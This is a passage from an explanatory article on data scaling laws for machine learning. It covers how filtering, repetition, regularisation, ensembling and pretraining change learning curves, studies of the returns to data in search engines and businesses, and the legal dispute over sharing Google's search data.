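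Both grammars would need equally peaked next-token distributions, with a similar share of contexts where the top tokens are almost equally likely. Choosing grammars whose entropy can be calculated would also help, because then nobody would have to estimate the floor from the learning curve. A second set of runs could keep γ and b constant and make the distributions flatter, which should change the exponent only if the softmax causes it.

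Researchers would need to train each grammar's networks at two scales, small ones of fixed size and ones large enough for the data, to show whether the values near 0.5 come from limiting the network. They could measure the loss at each context length to test whether usable context is the bottleneck. If it is, predictions from 10 tokens should stop improving long before predictions from 100 do. They could also follow individual tokens, since *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that a smooth average curve can consist of many separate learning events.

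Training the same networks for eight passes over an eighth of the text could test the claim about steps. If the number of training steps matters more than the amount of unique text, these networks should end with nearly the same loss as networks trained once on all of the text.

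## Experiments that change the data: filtering, repetition and pretraining

Developers can also change how error depends on the amount of data by filtering or rewriting the training set, training on it several times, or starting from a model that has already learned from other data. In the formula E + B·n^(−β), such a change may lower the floor E, lower the coefficient B or raise the data exponent β. If a change makes every example worth k ordinary ones, kn replaces n, which multiplies B by k^(−β) and leaves β unchanged. With β = 0.24 and k = 5, the reducible error falls by about a third, whatever the size of the training set.

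### Filtering and rewriting web text

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 training sets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered 14 of them in various ways and used a language model to rewrite some or all of the text in the other nine. They then trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the standard loss formula to the results. Both B and β differed between training sets.

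In one comparison, a language model rewrote web pages as questions and answers. The last two columns are calculated from the published fits, assuming a model so large that its size no longer affects the error.

| Training text | B | β | Floor E | Loss at 1 billion tokens | Loss at 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages only | 4,202 | 0.321 | 1.42 | 6.85 | 2.66 |
| One third rewritten | 4,791 | 0.341 | 1.41 | 5.50 | **2.26** |
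| Two thirds rewritten | 4,194 | 0.337 | 1.53 | 5.42 | 2.35 |
| All rewritten | 1,586 | 0.291 | 1.43 | **5.24** | 2.43 |

Rewriting everything cuts B by more than half but also makes the curve less steep. It gives the lowest loss at a billion tokens, but both mixtures give a lower loss at 100 billion, so a developer who chose a training set from a billion-token trial would choose the wrong one for a 100-billion-token run. Rewriting a third of the text raises β slightly, so halving the reducible loss takes 7.6 times as much data instead of 8.7 times.

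Filtering can involve the same tradeoff. After a filter based on perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text), B was 1,537 and β was 0.23. Further removing offensive content, garbled text and pages with few important links lowered B to 210 and β to 0.16, and left the floor almost unchanged. By these fits, the heavier filtering is better up to about 3 trillion tokens, and the lighter filtering is better beyond that. Rounding in the published exponents alone could move this crossover by nearly a factor of ten either way.

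The exact exponents for the filtered sets are doubtful. With B = 1,537 and β = 0.23, the reducible loss at a billion tokens would be 13, which is worse than guessing at random among 100,000 tokens (11.5). Filters with a larger B also tend to have a larger β (rank correlation 0.96). The same pattern appears when the data only loosely determine the fit, because a larger B can offset a larger β. When Ardalani and colleagues changed the test text, the ranking of the filters by β was only weakly preserved (average correlation 0.32). For rewritten text the average correlation was 0.91, so those differences in β are more credible.

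Removing duplicates had one of the largest effects. Dropping exact copies left 83% of the text, and Ardalani and colleagues estimate that it cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. In their fits, B fell from 442 to 157, β fell slightly and the floor fell from 0.50 to 0.05. The lower floor is puzzling, because the best possible predictor of a test text doesn't depend on the training set. Either the training sets cover the test text to different degrees, or the fitted floors are inaccurate.

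Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found a smaller difference between FineWeb, a collection of web text, and a heavily filtered version of it. β was 0.43 for FineWeb and 0.46 for the filtered version, so halving the reducible loss takes 5.1 times as much ordinary text or 4.5 times as much filtered text.

### Choosing the most informative examples

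Most filters remove bad text and leave a fairly ordinary sample of the rest. Choosing the examples the model would learn most from could, in principle, make error fall faster than any power law. For example, when a model learns a price threshold between 0 and 1 from random sales, its error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of sales. If we could always train on a sale in the middle of the range where the threshold might still lie, each sale would halve that range, and 20 sales would narrow it to about a millionth.

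Sorscher and colleagues developed this idea in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). They showed that with ideal selection, error can fall faster than a power law and approach an exponential decline. Error also fell faster than a power law in their experiments with image classifiers. It is better to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce.

However, error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, not the number collected. To find a sale inside a gap of one millionth, we need about a million sales to choose from. Selection therefore reduces training time more reliably than it reduces data collection. It also requires a score that identifies informative examples before training, and Sorscher and colleagues found that most existing scores worked poorly on ImageNet.

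The later results for web text are much more modest. Ardalani and colleagues described all their filtered sets with ordinary power laws. But their filters aren't designed to select the examples that a particular model would learn most from, so the results don't directly test ideal selection.

### Why a repeated example is worth less

If we enter each of our 6,000 house sales twice, the average price in every bin and the error stay the same. Adding 6,000 new sales instead would halve the estimation error. Repeating examples can still help a neural network by reducing optimisation error, but it adds no information about the world. After many passes, the network starts to learn accidental details of its examples, and its test error can rise.

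In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes over a text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. They replaced the number of tokens in the standard formula with an effective number:

effective tokens = U·(1 + R\*·(1 − e^(−r/R\*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of extra passes after the first, and R\* sets how quickly the extra passes lose their value. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the formula to those runs and got R\* = 23.8. Four passes are then worth 3.8U tokens of new text, and no number of passes is worth more than 24.8U.

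This formula has the same R\* for every model and training set. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let it vary. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, and either repeated the text or added paraphrases by a small language model. Their fits give these limits for models with 20 unique tokens per parameter:

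| Parameters | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrases can add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 times the original text | 35 times |
| 600 million | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

Qin and colleagues extrapolate in the same way and conclude that, near this ratio, four passes are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters, and that smaller models benefit from more passes and larger ones from fewer. The result for paraphrases may depend on the model that wrote them, which had only 1.7 billion parameters.

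Repetition also makes the error curve less steep in these fits. For a model of fixed size, R\* falls as U^(−0.42), so repetition adds most when unique text is scarce. While R\* is large, the effective amount of text grows only as about U^0.58, which reduces the exponent from 0.435 to about 0.25. Error is lower everywhere with unlimited repetition, but the advantage shrinks as unique text grows.

### A formula with an overfitting term

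Effective tokens can never fall as passes are added, so Muennighoff's formula can't describe a loss that rises. Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens as new ones and add a separate penalty:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + r))^β + P·r^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

The first three terms are the standard formula. Its data term depends on the total number of tokens processed, so it falls with every pass. The last term is the error added by overfitting. It is zero for a single pass, grows with the number of extra passes r and the model size N, and shrinks as the amount of unique text U increases.

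In their main experiment, δ = 1.675, κ = 1.345 and γ = 0.636. Doubling the number of extra passes multiplies the penalty by 3.2, and doubling the model size multiplies it by 2.5. Doubling the unique text divides it by 1.8. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Total loss | New tokens that would give the same loss |
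|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 | 200 million |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 | 395 million |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 730 million |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 980 million |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 550 million |

Four passes over the same data help about 90% as much as 800 million new tokens, which is close to the older finding. Eight passes give the lowest loss, and sixteen give a higher loss than four.

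The formula explained 99% of the variation in loss among runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for Muennighoff's. It also led to a better choice of model size and number of passes. With 250 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, its optimum was 700 million parameters and five passes. The standard formula's, which treats repeated text as new, was 280 million parameters and twelve passes. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger one had a loss 0.10 nats lower.

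Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a rival formula in which overfitting depends on model size and unique data but not on the number of passes. It differs from Lovelace and colleagues' formula partly because they record the loss at the end of training, while Bryant and Liu record the lowest loss at any point during training, so passes after that point cannot raise the recorded loss. The loss their formula predicts also stays below that of a model that has learned nothing. They tested the formula on images, a physics simulation and text, and in 16 of 18 tests it predicted the results of larger runs better than the alternatives they compared.

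### Stronger regularisation and averaging models

The overfitting penalty depends partly on training settings. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at every step, limits how closely the network can fit accidental details. Raising it to ten times the usual value reduced the penalty by about 70% in a simpler version of Lovelace's formula. The higher value also raised the loss after a single pass, so it helps only when text is scarce enough to need repeating.

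With weight decay fixed, that formula implies that on 100 million unique tokens, even the best use of a computing budget gives a higher loss once the budget passes a certain size. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, trace this partly to the fixed weight decay. In their experiments, the best weight decay grew with model size and the number of passes through the data, and fell with the amount of unique text. Adjusting it and averaging the predictions of several models lowered the best loss from 3.35 nats to under 3.20.

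*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result on how far these methods can go. The experiments allowed unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay, adding passes or parameters eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss reached was 3.75. With weight decay of up to about 30 times the usual value, the loss fell steadily with model size, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The results with the usual weight decay, like the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues, are evidence against Liu and Gore's view that training steps are the main limit.

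Averaging independently trained networks lowered the error further. The networks start from different random weights and see the text in different orders, so their mistakes partly cancel. If the mistakes were independent, averaging M networks would give 1 − 1/M of the largest possible gain, or half with two networks and 80% with five. Kim and colleagues estimate that infinitely many networks of infinite size would reach an error of 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

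The figure of 5.17 is therefore an extrapolated limit, not a measured result. A trained ensemble of five networks, each with 1.4 billion parameters, matched the standard method using 3.75 times less text, and a single large network with strong weight decay did so using 2.09 times less. Kim and colleagues also showed that users can keep most of an ensemble's advantage while running only one network. They trained a network with 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

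These methods seem to lower the coefficient without changing the exponent. Across training sets from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, the fitted exponents for all three methods were between 0.23 and 0.24, with floors between 1.89 and 1.96. If that pattern holds, the roughly fivefold saving would be the same at any scale. But these training sets cover only a factor of eight in size, and today's largest are about 10,000 times larger than the largest tested here.

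The fitted slope also depends on the formula. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used a formula in which the benefit of data depends on model size. This formula fitted Kim's published runs better than the additive one did. On their own runs, which also used strong weight decay, it gave an exponent of 0.125 and a floor of 0.31. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss would take 256 times as much text, compared with 18 times at Kim's exponent of 0.24. They also found that training on sentences with randomly hidden words, as well as complete ones, had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much text.

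Larger multipliers in other studies may only reflect a weaker baseline. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report a 12.9-fold saving on 100 million tokens in *q0*. They save many copies of a network during a few long training runs, train each copy partly to imitate the previous one, and learn how much weight to give each copy's predictions. Their baseline is a different training program from Kim's, and averaging eight independent networks already gave a saving of about 10-fold.

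Averaging is worthwhile only when there is a lot of computation relative to the amount of text. According to a rule that Baron and colleagues fitted to their results, adding a second network becomes worthwhile at about 2×10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for 100 million tokens. The rule gives about 9×10²⁶ for a trillion tokens, but this extrapolates far beyond their largest training set of 400 million.

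### What earlier training is worth

A model of house prices in a small town can start from weights trained on a million sales elsewhere. Those weights already reflect roughly how floor area and age affect prices, so the model only has to learn from the local sales how the town differs.

Researchers measure this benefit by training the same network twice, once from the earlier weights and once from scratch. Suppose the pretrained network reaches a certain error with 500 local sales, and the one trained from scratch needs 10,000 to match it. The effective data transferred is the difference, 9,500 sales. In this example, pretraining has the same effect as multiplying the local data by 20.

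Hernandez and colleagues introduced this measure in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained networks on English text and then on Python code. When code was scarce, the effective data transferred grew as about the 0.18th power of the amount of code and the 0.38th power of the number of parameters. A larger network therefore benefits more from the same pretraining, but adding code increases the transfer only slowly.

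Pretraining can make error fall more slowly as task examples are added. When nearly all the effective data come from pretraining, the amount of effective data grows only as n^0.18, so the error on the new task falls as n^(−0.18β). If β is 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 when training from scratch but only 0.09 after pretraining, and halving the reducible error then takes about 2,200 times as many task examples instead of four times as many. The pretrained network still has lower error throughout, and its curve is flatter because pretraining has already taught it most of what the first few examples would have.

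With more task data, the advantage of pretraining shrinks and the slope returns to its usual value. If the 0.18th power also held for house prices, pretraining would have the same effect as multiplying the data by 20 at 500 sales, by 3.9 at 5,000 and by 1.07 at 500,000. Pretraining doesn't lower the irreducible error, because the inputs stay the same.

How developers use the new data also matters. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text and averaged its scores on three mathematics tests:

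| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6% |
| The same text, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same text, smaller batches and several passes | 35.8% |
| Average of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2% |

Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But smaller batches alone gave nearly 40% of the improvement over the usual settings, so those settings were far from the best use of 4 billion tokens. All these models also started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment shows how efficiently they learned from the new text and doesn't measure the effective data transferred.

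### A fixed multiplier and a steeper slope

Suppose the reducible error now falls with β = 0.24, and we can choose between three improvements. One makes every example worth 5.17 times as much at any scale. Another raises β to 0.30 but doesn't help at the current amount of data. The third is pretraining that is worth 20 times the data now and fades as in the house-price example. The table shows the reducible error as a share of its present value:

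| Training data | No change | Fixed multiplier of 5.17 | β = 0.30 | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present amount | 100% | 67% | 100% | 49% |
| 10 times | 58% | 39% | 50% | 42% |
| 1,000 times | 19% | 12.8% | 12.6% | 18.8% |

Pretraining is best at the present amount of data, and the fixed multiplier is best at ten times as much. If the data grow by a factor x, the steeper slope is worth x^0.25 times as much data, which is 1.8 for x = 10 and 5.6 for x = 1,000. It overtakes the multiplier at about x = 700, or about 140 billion tokens when starting from 200 million. At the 15.6 trillion tokens used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, the steeper slope would be worth 17 times as much data.

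A steeper slope is therefore much more valuable than a fixed multiplier to a developer planning a very large run, but it is also much harder to verify. At ten times the data, raising β from 0.24 to 0.30 lowers the reducible error by only 13% compared with leaving β unchanged, and a small mistake in estimating the floor could hide that difference or make it appear when it isn't there.

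## Returns to data in deployed systems and businesses

Deployed systems give a business the best evidence of whether more data will improve its product and earnings, because they have real users, changing data and money at stake. But a company's software and users usually change along with its data, which makes the effect of the data hard to isolate. The most useful field studies therefore compare different amounts of data within one system.

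### Demand forecasts at Amazon

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied the accuracy of demand forecasts using Amazon's sales records. Statistical theory suggests a relative error of order 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is the number of time periods for each product. In Amazon's data, longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns, but adding more products made almost no difference.

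A kettle's past sales help predict its sales next month, but the sales records of a thousand garden hoses probably don't. A company can therefore double its database by adding other products and improve its forecasts very little. Products that stay on sale for years may also be easier to forecast for reasons other than their longer sales histories, which is hard to rule out without an experiment.

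### Rare queries on search engines

Search engines record which links people click after each query and use these records to rank links in later searches. In April 2020, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine, which they report in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025). Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of click data, from 0.1% of its records to all of them, while keeping its algorithm fixed. Human assessors rated the results for 493 of the queries at five of these amounts, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

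| Queries by popularity | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Effect of more click data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | levels off at about 20% of the records |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | levels off at about 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | still improving at 100% |
| Other 75% | 1.0 | 56% | still improving at 100% |

Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's on popular queries but much worse on rare ones. This resembles Hutter's model, where rare items keep the average error falling slowly.

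Klein and colleagues call their estimates conservative, partly because they didn't retrain the algorithm on the smaller amounts of data, and retraining would have made its results worse. But the way they simulated less data may have made the curve for rare queries too steep near its upper end. They multiplied the number of clicks on each link by the chosen share and rounded down, so a link with a single click lost it as soon as the share fell to 90%. If they had deleted a tenth of all clicks at random, nine in ten such links would have kept their click.

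Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied a much larger search engine, Microsoft's Bing. They used its internal logs to measure how the click-through rate, a standard measure of relevance, rose on new queries as Bing collected data about them. The rate rose with the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling of the data added the same amount. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, but they describe this estimate as more speculative than their other results because it rests on strong assumptions. If Bing then had about nine times as much data, as its 11% market share in their model suggests, each doubling would add about 0.4 percentage points.

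Over a ninefold range, a logarithmic curve looks almost the same as a power law with a small exponent, so it is consistent with the power laws measured elsewhere.

Klein and colleagues also describe a randomised trial at a smaller Chinese search engine that received search suggestions from the market leader. Cutting off this supply reduced clicks on suggestions by 4.6%. The trial compared only two situations, so it can't show whether returns diminish. It also can't isolate the effect of data, because the leader's suggestions reflect its algorithm too.

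### More users or more facts about each user

The number of examples, n, is usually the number of users or transactions. A company can also record more about each user, which gives the model new inputs and can lower the irreducible error. Adding examples and adding inputs can have quite different returns.

Schaefer (2025), in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?*, considers a company with so many users that estimation error is negligible. All variables follow a joint normal distribution, and the correlation between any two is a random draw from a distribution with mean zero and variance v. Schaefer proves that each new variable then reduces the expected squared error by more than the one before. If k variables explain a share R² of the outcome's variance, the result is approximately, for large k,

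R² = k·v/(1 − R²)

With v = 0.001 (a typical correlation of about 0.03), the first 100 variables explain 11% of the variance and the next 100 explain another 16%. The existing variables predict part of each new one, and only the remainder can add information. The remainder's contribution is its squared covariance with the outcome divided by its variance. As variables accumulate, the remainder's variance shrinks but its squared covariance with the outcome doesn't, on average, so each new variable explains more.

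Increasing returns can't continue once the error approaches zero. They also depend on how the variables are correlated. If the mean correlation isn't zero, the variables overlap, and in Schaefer's simulations returns first diminish and then increase. If all the correlations are nearly equal, returns only diminish.

Schaefer then tested the idea on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Predictions of held-out ratings improved at an increasing rate as the number of films grew to 2,000, the most the data allowed. Of the earlier field studies, one with nine variables found diminishing returns, while one that predicted illness from health records found increasing returns. Schaefer suggests that nine variables may be too few to reach the increasing part of the curve.

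Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, studies how the two kinds of growth interact. Suppose the recorded facts could explain a share S of the outcome's variance if their effects were known exactly. After learning those effects from n examples, the model explains about

S / (1 + (1/S − 1)/n)

For a fixed S, additional examples have diminishing returns. Raising S from 1% to 2% multiplies the explained share by 2.7 with 100 examples but by 2.0 with 10,000, because better inputs also make the effects easier to estimate when data are scarce. Colla Rizzi finds that examples and facts increase each other's value while both are scarce and substitute for each other once they are plentiful. On this theory, forcing a large company to share its data would help competitors most in young markets.

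### Old data can stop helping

Tastes, prices and language change, so a business's old examples can differ from future cases. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2020), in *Time and the Value of Data*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on Reddit posts from different months and measured how well it predicted the next word in current text. 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text trained the model about as well as 50 megabytes of current text. Halving the data raises the reducible error by 23% when the exponent β is 0.3 and by 7% when it is 0.1.

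They also prove that even an infinite amount of old data can be less useful than a limited amount of new data. For example, suppose individual house prices have a variance of 1 and the average has moved by 0.1 since last year. Unlimited sales from last year would give us the old average exactly, but using it to estimate the current average would give a squared error of 0.01. A hundred current sales would give the same error on average, and more would give a smaller one.

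Adding old data can increase the error. With 1,000 current sales, the squared error is 0.001. Adding 1,000 old sales with equal weight moves the estimate halfway towards the old average and triples the error to 0.003. Giving the old sales less weight can work better than deleting them. If together they get a twelfth of the total weight, the error is 8% lower than with current sales alone.

Valavi and colleagues conclude that a competitor with enough recent data can beat a company with a huge archive. That weakens the advantage incumbents get from their past data, but a company with ten times as many customers also collects new data ten times as fast.

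Some businesses can't buy more historical data. Monthly stock returns, for example, provide only one new observation per month. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) found that their forecasts of US stock market returns were worse than always predicting zero. They estimate that at least 20% of the variance in returns is predictable in principle, and they attribute the models' failure to having too many inputs for so few months. Poor results on a small dataset therefore don't show that more data wouldn't help.

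### What a lead in accuracy is worth

Suppose two companies sell automatic house valuations and use the same method, with β = 0.3. One has data on 1 million past sales and the other on 10 million. The larger company's reducible error is 10^(−0.3) times the smaller one's, or about half. If the floor is 5% and the smaller company's reducible error is two percentage points, its average error is 7% and the larger company's is about 6%.

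A bank needs a million valuations a year and normally pays $10 for each. Every percentage point of error costs it $1 per valuation. The value of the larger company's lead depends on how the bank buys:

| How the bank chooses | What the lead is worth per year |
|---|---|
| Pays $1 more for each point of accuracy | $1 million |
| Splits its orders between all companies with errors below 7.5% | nothing |
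| Accepts only errors below 6.5% | $5 million in extra sales, compared with an equal split |
| Buys everything from the most accurate company | $5 million in extra sales, compared with an equal split |

The smaller company would need 2.6 million sales to get its error below 6.5%. Under the last rule, it would lose the whole contract even with 9 million sales, although its error would then be only 0.03 points higher than its rival's. But if it can lower its price, a discount of a little over $1 would win the bank back from a rival whose error is one point lower.

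Search engines are free to use, so a weaker one can't compete by charging less. Klein and colleagues argue that users therefore have little reason to choose one that isn't the best, which would make search resemble the last row of the table.

A field experiment by Allcott and colleagues with 2,354 American desktop users found a weaker response to quality. The researchers paid some Google users to try Bing and, for part of this group, used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's results. These users noticed the worse results, but the drop in Bing's share, 3.4 percentage points, was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a drop of up to 9 points, so quality may matter more than the estimate suggests.

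Familiarity with Bing had a clearer effect. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. Among those who had accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept using it afterward.

### When better products attract more data

A small lead could also grow, because better predictions improve the product, a better product attracts more customers, and their transactions produce more data. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, call this a data feedback loop. In their model, the loop can give a company with little data increasing returns, even if the learning curve itself has diminishing returns. A company may then sell at a loss or give its product away to collect data, while another with too little data earns too little to expand.

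In this model, returns to data eventually diminish because prediction error can't fall below the irreducible error and old data lose value as conditions change. The model has many small companies that take market prices as given, so it doesn't show that the loop creates monopolies. Klein and colleagues cite another model in which the loop can create one. In that model, user data make innovation cheaper for the larger company, and rivals stop investing because they expect the larger company to copy any improvement quickly.

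The loop's strength depends on how much extra data improes the product and how many customers that improvement attracts. Allcott and colleagues estimate that both effects are weak for Bing. In their simulations, the loop strengthens the effect of other policies on market shares by only about 1%.

### The dispute over Google's search data

Courts are now considering whether large datasets protect incumbents. In August 2024, a US federal court ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. The final judgment, which lasts six years, requires Google to share user data and parts of its search index with qualified competitors, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

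Both sides have appealed. Google argues in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that sharing would endanger users' privacy and discourage rivals from building their own products. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and a group of states are appealing because the court imposed only modest limits. The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on October 21.

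In support of data sharing, the American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief* quotes the trial court's finding that Google's "massive scale advantage" is a key reason it is the only real choice as a default search engine. Klein and colleagues add that Google could still use any data it shared, so sharing would remove only its exclusive access. They consider mandatory sharing necessary for more competition, but probably not sufficient.

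In *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing*, Manne, Auer and Zúñiga (2026) argue against relying on data sharing. They say that data are worth little without good engineers, ranking software and a web index, and that returns to more data diminish quickly. They quote Google's former chief economist Hal Varian, who said that making an estimate twice as good requires a sample four times as large.

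Varian's rule corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, at which a company with a tenth of a competitor's data has 3.2 times the competitor's reducible error. The rule therefore doesn't show that a lead in data is harmless. At an exponent of 0.1, the same company has only 1.3 times the error, so incumbents gain less from a given lead when the learning curve is flatter. Both curves have diminishing returns, so diminishing returns alone don't settle the dispute.

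Manne and colleagues also cite Google's expert at the trial, whose analysis attributed only about 3% of the quality gap between Google and Bing to user data. That figure is the ratio of a 0.113-point difference between two versions of Google's own system to the 3.924-point gap between Google and Bing. It is evidence of how data affect Google's software, and a smaller search engine with different software could benefit more or less.

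Simulations by Allcott and colleagues also predict that sharing data would have little effect on market share. If Bing received Google's click data, Google's share would stay the same after rounding. Making users well informed and attentive, without sharing any data, would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. But Bing already has far more data than Cliqz had, so the simulations don't rule out that shared data would greatly improve a small newcomer's search results, though users might not switch even then.

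Privacy rules may remove much of that improvement. The European Union's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to share search data with rivals, but only in anonymised form. The measures the European Commission proposed in April 2026 would remove long queries and those with rare words, because these can reveal who typed them. In the Cliqz experiment, more data kept improving the results only for rare queries.
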